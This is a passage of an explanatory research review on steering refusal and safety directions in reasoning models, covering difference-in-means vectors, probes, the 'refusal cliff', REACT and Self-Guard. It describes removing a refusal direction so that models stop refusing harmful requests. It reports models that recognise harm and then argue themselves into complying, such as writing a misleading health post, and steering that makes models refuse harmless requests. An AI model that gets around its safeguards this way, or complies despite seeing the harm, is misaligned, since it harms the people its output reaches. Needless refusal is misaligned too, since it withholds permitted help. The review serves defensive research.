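# Steering Refusal and Safety Directions While a Reasoning Model Thinks

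## Reasoning models, refusal directions and activation steering

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. The model keeps a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes, and whoever runs the model can add a fixed vector to those numbers at a chosen point. In 2024, interpretability researchers reported that adding one such vector to a chat model makes it refuse requests it would otherwise answer. This is attractive to anyone who wants safer models, because it takes only one vector addition and leaves the weights unchanged.

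Many newer models are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. This gives defenders who want the model to refuse harmful requests hundreds or thousands of extra tokens in which to intervene, but they must recheck much of what researchers learned from chat models.

### The layout of one generation

A chat model goes straight from the prompt to its reply. A reasoning model puts a thinking phase in between:

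```
[ prompt: request + template ]  [ thinking phase: t0 t1 t2 ... ]  [ answer ]
                             ^                                 ^
                      prompt boundary                 closing thinking tag
```

The template is a set of fixed tokens that the software wraps around the user's request to mark where the request ends and the model's own text begins. The last few of these tokens form the prompt boundary. After them, the model generates text one token at a time, and its thinking tokens are numbered t0, t1, t2 and so on.

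Models learn this layout in training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave its model a template with the reasoning between thinking tags and the answer after them, and rewarded the model for keeping to that format. As training went on, the reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead write their reasoning into an "analysis" channel and their answer into a "final" one. OpenAI warns developers that it has not trained the chain of thought to the same safety standards as the final output, and tells them not to show it to users. So a model can produce harmful text while thinking even when it refuses in its answer.

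The layout affects when the model has to decide whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a chat model's first generated tokens are already the start of its reply, such as "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". Whatever leads the model to refuse or comply therefore has to happen by the end of the prompt. The architecture allows a chat model to open with "Sure" and refuse a paragraph later, but safety training does little to produce that behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) is the usual source for the finding that such training acts mainly on the first few output tokens.

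A reasoning model produces a chain of thought before it answers, so it could decide whether to refuse at the prompt boundary, somewhere in the chain of thought, or at the step from thinking to answering. Here, "decide" means reaching the point after which the outcome rarely changes. The model may often decide early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could often predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first thinking token.

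### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind all of these models, is a stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom as a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector before passing it up. The attention part of a layer adds information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) adds the result of further processing on the token itself. With $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, one layer does this:

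$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(l)}\big)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of treating this running sum as a channel, called the residual stream. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector the stream holds for that token there. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

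*Chain of Risk* (2026), a paper on safety failures in reasoning models, reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has 28 layers and that each hidden state has 1,536 numbers. This small model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Across all layers, its hidden states contain about 43,000 numbers per token.

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a vector added from outside carries through to later layers. The vector also affects later tokens, because they attend to the edited one. If the edit changes which token the model writes next, that token becomes part of the text the model continues from. One edit early in the thinking phase can therefore alter everything after it.

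### Difference in means and activation addition

To steer toward refusal one needs a vector that stands for refusal. The common recipe is almost embarrassingly simple. Collect a group $A$ of requests that show the behaviour and a group $B$ that do not, run the model on both, record the hidden state at the same layer and the same token position, and subtract the averages:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h^{(l)}(x)$$

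This is the difference in means. Nobody trains anything; the calculation is two averages and a subtraction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) credits the method to work by Turner, Rimsky and Belrose and their colleagues, and credits to Turner's group the step that puts the vector to use, activation addition:

$$h'^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \alpha\, r^{(l)}$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the behaviour of group $A$.

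Here is the whole procedure with invented numbers, for an imaginary model whose hidden states have only two entries. Suppose three refused requests give the states (5, 6), (7, 4) and (6, 8), and three answered requests give (2, 3), (4, 1) and (3, 2). The averages are (6, 6) and (3, 2), so the refusal direction is

$$r = (6,6) - (3,2) = (3,4),$$

which has length 5. A new harmful request now arrives with the state $h = (4, 3)$. To see where it lies between the two groups, project it onto the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), that is, multiply entry by entry and add. The refused average scores 8.4 on this scale, the answered average 3.4, and the new request 4.8, so it sits closer to the answered group and the imaginary model would probably comply. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the edit gives

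$$h' = (4,3) + 0.5\,(3,4) = (5.5,\; 5),$$

which scores 7.3, on the refusal side of the midpoint of 5.9. Movement at right angles to $r$ is zero, so whatever the model stores there survives the edit.

In the toy case, setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the average answered request exactly onto the average refused one. The edit moves every request by the same amount, so a harmless request at (3, 2) also moves, from 3.4 to 5.9, which is the midpoint. Both effects are harder to see in 1,536 dimensions.

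The value of $\alpha$ alone is also a poor measure of how strong the edit is, because the strength depends on the lengths of $r$ and the hidden states. The relative perturbation accounts for both lengths by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of a hidden state. In the example, the added vector has length 2.5 and the six recorded states have an average length of about 6.2, so the relative perturbation is about 0.4.

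### The single direction in chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed the difference in means at every layer and every template token after the instruction, and kept the vector that worked best on a small validation set.

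They then added that vector, at the layer it came from and at every token position, while the models read 100 harmless instructions. The models, which normally answer such instructions, began to refuse them. Asked to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B declined and justified this by saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The researchers took this as evidence that current safety training is brittle.

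Together, the two interventions are good evidence that the direction causally affects refusal in chat models, and the range of models tested makes it unlikely that the result is specific to one family. But later work found more than one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose work is reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), found cones containing infinitely many directions that can each mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and finds a different direction for each. Steering along any of them still gives much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, so a single vector may be good enough for a defender to control refusal, even though it doesn't fully describe it.

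Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the two groups in the 2024 experiment differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses. Comparing the groups is therefore not enough to determine whether the vector between them represents the harmfulness of the request or the model's upcoming refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal are different directions

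Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2) and read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template.

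At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model later answered mostly clustered with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it later refused clustered with other harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests clustered instead by whether the model refused them. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed two difference-in-means directions, a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction (harmful minus harmless) and a refusal direction from the end of the template (refused minus accepted).

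The two point in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averages about 0.1 on Llama2. For comparison, the average cosine similarity between hidden states and the refusal direction is 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests can produce refusals. On Llama3, the refusal rate at the best layer was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction was much weaker on Llama2 and Qwen2. The refusal rate is therefore not enough to determine what a vector does inside the model. To find out, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The correct answer for a harmless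 request is "No", which is also a typical start to a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The harmfulness vector makes models refuse ordinary requests, which is better explained by a change in how the model represents the request than by a preference for agreeable words.

Because the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, a defender can use them for different purposes. The harmfulness direction is useful for detecting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether a request's hidden states lie nearer the harmful or the harmless average, using only 100 examples of each and no second model. On harmless requests that the chat models had wrongly refused, it was right 78.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, against 50%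 to 84.4% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. With Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests phrased persuasively, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, but only 53.5% of those wrapped in jailbreak templates, against 91.4%. The harmfulness signal also barely changed when fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals, so it may remain detectable even in a model that no longer refuses.

The refusal direction is the more dependable of the two for steering, at least in chat models, where the reply starts immediately and a few refusing words are usually enough to produce a refusal. It is less clear whether this holds when a model first thinks for a thousand tokens. If the model is steered toward refusing words but still represents the request as harmless, it might reason its way back to answering. This could not happen in these experiments because the chat models had no thinking phase.

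### What a defender has to settle

Carrying the method over to reasoning models raises three practical questions.

A direction found in a chat model may not work in a reasoning model, even though many open reasoning models descend from ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for instance, is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on roughly 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, as Yamaguchi and colleagues describe. The two models' hidden states are the same size, so a vector from one can be added to the other's, but it may not represent the same thing after all that training. The method for chat models also extracts the vector at the end of the prompt, where a chat model is about to begin its reply but a reasoning model is about to begin a thought.

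Steering methods differ in which tokens they modify. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at every position, while *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned safety direction to only one early thinking token.

Steering too strongly can damage a model's reasoning. A chat model needs only a sentence or two to refuse, but a reasoning model given a harmless maths problem has to produce a long and correct derivation while being steered, and a large enough vector moves its hidden states into regions it did not encounter in training. Zhang and colleagues capped the relative perturbation at 0.55 when they set the strength for their two smaller models. A defender also needs to test the strength on harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) warns that adding a refusal vector to every prompt causes over-refusal and worse performance on ordinary tasks, and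 concludes that plain steering is not fit for real deployment. This problem has led to interest in a gate, a test on the hidden state that decides whether to steer a given request.

All of this requires reading and writing hidden states as the model runs, which a customer of a commercial API cannot do. *Chain of Risk* includes closed models in its survey of safety failures but leaves them out of its steering experiments for this reason. The public evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mainly the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, along with Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Most of these have between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1 itself. A company could steer its own closed model in the same way, but outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

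## Finding where a reasoning model decides to refuse

A defender needs to know when the model settles on refusing or answering before adding a vector, because steering after that point means reversing the outcome instead of influencing it. Researchers have looked for that point by resampling, which means regenerating the text many times from a chosen place to see whether the outcome changes, and by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict the outcome from the model's hidden states.

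### Resampling whole chains

Yamaguchi and colleagues reason that if a model decides at the prompt boundary whether to refuse, the chain of thought it then writes should not affect its decision. If the chain does matter, answers that follow the same chain should agree with each other more than answers that follow different chains.

The researchers tested this on four open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-8B is distilled from a larger Qwen3 model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies in its chain of thought. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,946 prompts from five public benchmarks, ranging from plainly harmful to borderline. For this first experiment, they added 500 borderline prompts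 because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the others.

For each prompt, each model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a standard scoring scheme, without seeing the chains. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on how specific and convincing it is. gpt-oss-20b was also one of the models tested, so it scored its own answers too. Its scores differed slightly from those of GPT-4o-mini, the scheme's usual judge, on a sample of 200 answers.

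The comparison is between two standard deviations. Write $s_i$ for all the scores on prompt $i$, and $s_{ij}$ for the scores of the answers that follow chain $j$, with $k_i$ chains in all:

$$\sigma[s_i] \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\sigma[s_{ij}]$$

Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The spread within each chain is 0, but the spread over all the answers is 0.5. The difference between the two numbers is the part of the variation that comes from the choice of chain. These are the averages over all prompts:

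| Model | Mean score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain roughly halves the spread in the two DeepSeek distillations and almost removes it in gpt-oss-20b. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the chain causally influences refusal in all four models.

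The averages alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because five answers miss a rare outcome more often than 25 do. If a prompt gets a full answer one time in ten regardless of the chain, its expected spread is about 0.28 over 25 answers but only about 0.17 over five. The spread would therefore drop by more than a third even though the chain had no influence, and the drop for Qwen3-8B is about that size.

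Individual prompts give stronger evidence. Every model had some prompts where the overall spread was near 0.5 but the spread within each chain was near 0, meaning that answers after the same chain almost always agreed while different chains led to opposite results. If the chain had no influence on a prompt the model refused half the time, all five answers after one chain would agree about one time in 16, and this would happen for all five chains about once in a million prompts. So the chain settles the outcome for some prompts in each model. The experiment can't show that the model decided whether to refuse the remaining prompts before it began to think, since it could also reason its way to the same conclusion every time.

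### Resampling sentence by sentence

To find where in a chain of thought the model settles on an outcome, the researchers split each chain into sentences. They kept the first sentence and had the model write the rest of the chain and an answer ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. Once the ten results agree, the sentences kept so far have settled the outcome.

They ran this on 32 prompts for each of two models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the spread fell sharply near the start of the chain, often after a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b it fell gradually over the whole chain.

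Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the effect of the first sentence directly by giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B different opening sentences and generating 15 completions from each. The model mostly refused after openings that described the request as someone else's, and often answered after openings that took up the task as its own, even when the two sentences meant nearly the same thing. On one request about identity theft, the average score was 0.00 after one opening and 0.98 after another. The same openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models picked up the association from DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test that model.

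The 32 prompts are not typical, because all have an overall spread of at least 0.43 and a spread within chains of at most 0.03. The model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers each of them, and the chain almost fully determines which. This selection leaves out prompts that the model always refuses or always answers, and prompts where the outcome is still open when the thinking phase ends. The experiment therefore shows where in the chain the outcome forms when the chain determines it, but not how often that happens.

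The selection also complicates the comparison between the two models, because each has a different set of contested prompts. The published examples for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B include requests for help with identity theft and for a fake news story meant to cause panic. Those for gpt-oss-20b include a request for a post arguing against surrogacy and a question about what might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. A model might well take longer to decide whether to refuse the second kind, regardless of its training. Yamaguchi and colleagues add that the models differ in size as well as training, so they can't attribute the contrast to training alone.

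### The refusal cliff

Resampling works on text, so it can't show what the model represents internally along the way. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to follow refusal through the hidden states. Their probe is a logistic regression, which turns the hidden state $h_j$ at token $j$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top h_j + b)$$

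The vector $w$ does much the same job as the refusal direction. Yin and colleagues call the resulting probability the refusal score.

The researchers trained the probe on final-layer hidden states at the last token of the thinking phase. The refused examples were harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and the answered examples were harmless requests from a chat dataset. With 256 examples, the probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out data. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking phase.

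The study covers two groups of reasoning models. The first group, trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, includes QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Hermes 4. The second, trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, includes three DeepSeek-R1 distillations and two RealSafe-R1 models, which other researchers had trained further for safety.

In the models that did badly on safety benchmarks, the refusal score on harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. This drop, called the refusal cliff, falls on the closing template, the fixed tokens that end the thinking phase, and is larger in deeper layers. Before the drop, the score is about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on the benchmarks, showed little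 or no cliff, and in such models the score can rise at the end.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, although switching off many more can make the output collapse. This is good evidence that something at the closing template affects the answer, because a mere artifact of the probe would not change what the model writes.

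They also used the size of the cliff to choose training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 of 40,000 examples with the largest drop reduced the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, from 32.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the 7B Qwen distillation. Training on all 40,000 reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%. The other filters they tested kept 5,600 or more examples, so it is unclear how much worse 700 random examples would have done.

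The name "refusal score" is more doubtful. In the probe's training data, as in the 2024 chat-model experiment, every refused request was harmful and every answered one was harmless, so the probe may be detecting harm. At the closing template, it must be detecting more than that, because the score drops on harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. But Yin and colleagues did not train the probe on the middle of the chain, and a high score there may only mean that the model represents the request as harmful. This evidence does not justify their description of the plateau as "refusal intentions".

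### Recognising a risk without acting on it

The text of the chain can show a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates safety awareness, the ability to identify a risk, from safety compliance, the commitment to respond appropriately to an identified risk. It counts a model as aware if its chain contains a word or phrase from a fixed list, such as "harmful", "illegal" or "against policy", and measures compliance as one minus the attack success rate.

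The comparison used Qwen3-14B and four difficult benchmarks. A safety reminder in the prompt made awareness nearly perfect, but the model still complied with some harmful requests. The attack success rates were 6.8% on HarmBench, 6.3% on WildJailbreak and 14.4% on FORTRESS, and the model fulfilled 18.2% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. If awareness is close to 100%, the gap between awareness and refusal is roughly 6 to 18 percentage points. Without the reminder, the rates were between 33% and 47%.

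In one example, a user asks for a blog post that promotes an essential oil as a treatment for all mental health disorders. With the reminder in place, the model writes in its chain that it must not spread misleading information. It then notes that the user wants it to play down professional medical advice, looks for a compromise, and writes the promotional post. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, has a category called "refusal suppression" for chains in which the model recognises that it should refuse and then argues for complying anyway. The benchmark separates these from chains in which the model argues that the request is harmless. Steering that strengthens the harmfulness signal might help when the model argues that a request is harmless, but it adds little in refusal suppression, where the model already recognises the harm.

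A word list is a crude measure of awareness. The list used by Zheng and colleagues includes "sensitive", "false" and "incorrect", which can appear in a chain for many reasons, and a model can use the word "illegal" to say that a request is not illegal. Two annotators agreed well on whether the listed words indicated awareness in context, which helps, but mentioning harm is still a weak criterion. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter one, counting a sentence as safety-aware only if it recognises the harmful intent and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. By that standard, much of what Zheng and colleagues call awareness would not count, so the gap would shrink.

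The text can also mislead. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) found that a linear probe on hidden states from the chain predicted the final answer's safety better than people, large language models or text classifiers that read the chain. The text still has its own effect. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in one distilled model depended on both the activations and the written chain.

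### Whether early decisions and late drops conflict

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence can settle the outcome, while Yin and colleagues found that refusal disappears at the last few tokens. Ri and colleagues' probing results also point to an early decision. They trained a probe on the hidden state at t0 in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95. A probe given only the first word did little better than chance. The signal appeared in the last part of the prompt, before the model had generated anything.

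Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. The cliff appears mainly in poorly aligned models. Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in Phi-4-Reasoning and the Qwen3 thinking models, which belong to families that Ri and colleagues studied. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B shows both patterns, since its opening sentence often determines the outcome and its refusal score drops at the end.

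The prompts also differ. The sentence-level result comes from requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, while Yin and colleagues mostly averaged over plainly harmful requests.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the probe measures harmfulness during the thinking phase and refusal at the closing template. A model may commit to answering in its first sentence and still represent the request as harmful for the rest of the chain. The probe would then score high throughout the thinking phase and low at the closing template, where the hidden state has to encode what the model will do next. On this reading, the cliff is where the probe first detects an earlier decision. This would match the split between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models.

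Another result from Ri and colleagues fits this. They measured how far apart the hidden states of refused and answered requests are at each point in the chain. The separation was high at t0, fell through the middle and recovered at the end. If, during the plateau, requests the model will answer look much like requests it will refuse, the separation should be low there. The evidence is indirect because the two research groups used different measures and mostly different models.

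Experiments that cut the chain short are harder to reconcile with an early decision, because removing later sentences should make little difference if the first sentence has already settled the outcome. Yin and colleagues stopped the thinking phase early and made the model answer immediately, which reduced the cliff and produced more refusals. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 models were safest when they skipped thinking entirely, although forcing them to think for longer also helped.

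Ri and colleagues report that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the chain. They cut chains at that point, sampled eight responses from each, and found that the responses nearly always agreed. This doesn't show that the responses match what the full chain would have produced. A chain could consistently lead to refusal when cut at 20% and to compliance when complete, and the test would find high agreement at both points. The sentence-level method of Yamaguchi and colleagues avoids this problem because the model writes the rest of the chain before it responds.

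A more direct test is to turn thinking on and off. Ri and colleagues did this with 32 generations per prompt in each setting and found that the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, thinking shifted outcomes toward answering, the same direction as the cliff. In gpt-oss-20b, it shifted them toward refusing.

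*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) sorted the reasoning chains of four models on 1,000 harmful prompts by how harmful the reasoning was. Most chains stayed safe, but when the reasoning became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, locate the loss of refusal in a third place, the first generated token (t0), for the same three DeepSeek-R1 distillations that Yin and colleagues studied. They took refusal vectors from the matching chat models and measured how strongly each hidden state projected onto them. While the models processed a harmful prompt, the reasoning model's projections partly tracked those of its chat counterpart. At t0, the chat model's projection stayed high while the reasoning model's dropped. Relative to the typical size of the projections, the gap widened by 189% for the Llama pair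 and 100% for the 14B Qwen pair, but only 20% for the 7B Qwen pair.

However, only the chat model starts its reply at that token. Most of the distilled models' chains of thought began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. So some of the drop may only show that the reasoning model is not about to apologise. Intervening at that token did make answers safer, so the position matters even if the drop doesn't show where the model decides whether to refuse.

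Neither Yamaguchi's group nor Yin's ran both measurements on the same chains, which would be the obvious way to settle this. One could run a probe along chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B whose first sentence reliably leads to an answer. If the probe's score stayed high until a cliff at the end, that would suggest that the cliff only reveals a decision the model had already made. If the score were low from the first sentence onward, the cliff would have to come from other requests, where the model does switch from refusing to answering at the end. The probe's training data should include harmful requests that the model answered, so that it can't score well by detecting harm alone.

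## Extracting a safety direction from a reasoning model

A steering vector computed as the difference in means between harmful refusals and harmless answers captures everything that differs between the two groups on average. A probe trained on the same data has the same weakness. Building a direction therefore requires choosing which groups to contrast, and then the token position and layer at which to measure the difference.

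The 2024 work on chat models found a refusal direction by contrasting activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, a method that carries over poorly to reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted refusal directions from reasoning models and found that intervening on them affected refusal less reliably than in chat models and somewhat damaged general abilities. Borrowing a direction from a related chat model would avoid the need to extract one, if it still worked in the reasoning model. The alternative is to build a new vector from the reasoning model itself. REACT contrasts safe and unsafe reasoning about the same request, Self-Guard contrasts requests with and without a safety reminder, and *Chain of Risk* contrasts examples that judges rated safe or unsafe under twenty principles.

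### REACT: safe and unsafe reasoning about one request

Zhang and colleagues build their direction from trajectories, each of which is a chain of thought together with the answer that follows it. The procedure is:

1. Collect 170 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe trajectory. The prompts come from the public data of CAST, an earlier steering method, and cover the 45 harm categories of an early version of SORRY-Bench.
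2. Run the target model over each trajectory as fixed text, a technique called teacher forcing, and record the hidden state at t2, the third thinking token. The target model did not write all of the trajectories, but the recorded hidden states are its own.
3. Average the differences between the safe and unsafe states:

$$\delta_0 = \frac{1}{170}\sum_{i=1}^{170}\left(h_{i,\text{safe}} - h_{i,\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

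4. Refine $\delta_0$ on 32 of the pairs, so that adding it at t2 makes the rest of the safe chains likelier and the rest of the unsafe chains less likely.

Both trajectories in a pair share a prompt, so subtracting one from the other cancels out the topic of the request. If the safe and unsafe examples came from different prompts, the vector could just represent a difference in topic, such as whether the request is about weapons.

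The researchers measured the states at layer 20 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and at layer 17 in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen distillations. They took these layers from pilot work and did not tune them. On the Llama model, the choice of layer hardly mattered. In a single run, they trained a direction at each of five layers between 9 and 32 and steered with each one on 273 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. Depending on the layer, between 76.9% and 82.1% of the outputs were safe, compared with 26.7% without steering. An output counts as safe only if Llama Guard 3 classifies both the chain of thought and the answer as safe.

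Measuring at a thinking token weakens the plain average in step 3. A model processes tokens from left to right, so its hidden state at t2 depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to t2. If the safe and unsafe chains in a pair start with the same three tokens, their states at t2 are identical, and the pair adds zero to the sum no matter how the chains continue. In REACT's training data, 123 of the 170 pairs start with the same three tokens.

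If four pairs have the differences (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 2), their mean is (1, 0.5), which points the same way as the non-zero difference but is a quarter as long. A larger $\alpha$ restores the length, but the direction still depends on one pair. REACT's starting vector depends in the same way on 47 pairs, all of which diverge within their first three tokens, so it may partly capture just the difference between two stock opening phrases.

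### What the refinement adds

The refinement in step 4 can use all of the text that follows t2, including in pairs whose openings are identical. For one trajectory, let $C$ be the thinking tokens after t2, up to but not including the closing thinking tag. The quantity to control is the average negative log-likelihood of those tokens when the model runs with the vector added:

$$N(\delta) = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C}\log p\left(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j};\; h_{t_2}+\delta\right)$$

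Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_j$ the token at position $j$. A value of 1 means that the model gives each token a probability of about 0.37, in the geometric mean, and lower values mean that it finds the text more likely. The loss for each trajectory is

$$L(\delta) = \pm N(\delta) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{d},$$

with a plus sign for a safe trajectory and a minus sign for an unsafe one, where $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state. Minimising the loss makes the safe text likelier and the unsafe text less likely. The main run makes 80 updates, each on a single trajectory. The answers play no part in the loss, so any effect on them has to come through the reasoning.

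Zhang and colleagues include the last term, with $\lambda = 0.01$, to keep the vector short. The 8B direction reached a length of about 11.2, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the term comes to roughly 0.0003. That is probably too small to matter beside the likelihood term, so the limit on the number of updates likely does more to keep the vector short.

The refinement matters mostly when the edit has to be small. On the 8B model, the researchers scaled the plain mean difference and a refined vector to the same length and compared them over three runs. At half the usual length, the plain vector raised the share of safe outputs on the StrongREJECT prompts only from 30.7% to 36.1%, while a vector refined with ten updates raised it to 79.6%. At the full length, the plain vector did as well as the refined one, at 80.8% against 78.5%. A defender who can use the larger edit could apparently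 skip the optimisation, even though the plain vector comes from only 47 pairs.

The unsafe half of the objective is essential. Training only to make safe chains likelier gave a result of 38.3% at full length. This is probably because safe and unsafe chains share a lot of ordinary text, such as restatements of the request, so a vector can make the safe chains likelier just by favouring that text. Penalising the unsafe chains cancels much of the shared part.

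The optimisation is more reliable at some positions than others. Three training runs at t2 produced directions that raised the safe share by 48.7 to 49.6 percentage points, while three runs at t3, one token later, produced changes of −0.5, 6.4 and 28.6 points. The state at t3 can be steered, since the direction trained at t2 raised the safe share by 45.4 points when applied there. A failed direction may therefore only mean that training went badly, which is a reason to train more than once before ruling out a position.

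The starting vector can also matter. In a single-run comparison using a version of REACT that steers at the prompt boundary, 59.3% of outputs were safe when the optimisation started from a mean difference and 78.0% when it started from zero. This is odd, because the prompts within each pair are identical, so the mean difference at the boundary should also be zero. It isn't clear what the first starting point contained, but starting from zero seems a sound default for this version.

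### Pairing removes the topic but not the style

Safe and unsafe chains about the same request still differ in length, tone and vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues measured this on a separate set of 467 same-prompt pairs written by an 8B model. Length alone separated safe from unsafe chains with an AUROC of 0.83, and a classifier that used only the words in the chain reached 0.97. A probe on hidden states from early in the chain reached 0.70. A vector built from such pairs could therefore encode a writing style that tends to accompany safe answers.

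The vector seems to bring out a way of refusing that the model already had, rather than just making it copy the style of its training examples. For the StrongREJECT requests where steering turned an unsafe output into a safe one, Zhang and colleagues compared the first 20 words of each new answer with the model's own unsteered refusals and with the 170 safe training answers. The new answers were closer to the model's own refusals in 77% of cases, though the average gap in similarity was small, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

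The recipe's large gains all come from three DeepSeek distillations, so it may be less effective on other models. On Qwen3-8B, the same training pairs raised the share of safe outputs on StrongREJECT prompts by at most 5.9 points in a single run. However, that model already gave safe outputs for about 80% of the prompts, which left less room to improve, so the result doesn't show that the recipe fails outside the DeepSeek family.

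### Self-Guard: amplifying the effect of a safety reminder

Self-Guard, by Zheng and colleagues, uses the change that a short safety reminder causes in the hidden state as the safety direction. Unlike REACT, which needs a collection of unsafe reasoning, it needs no generated text.

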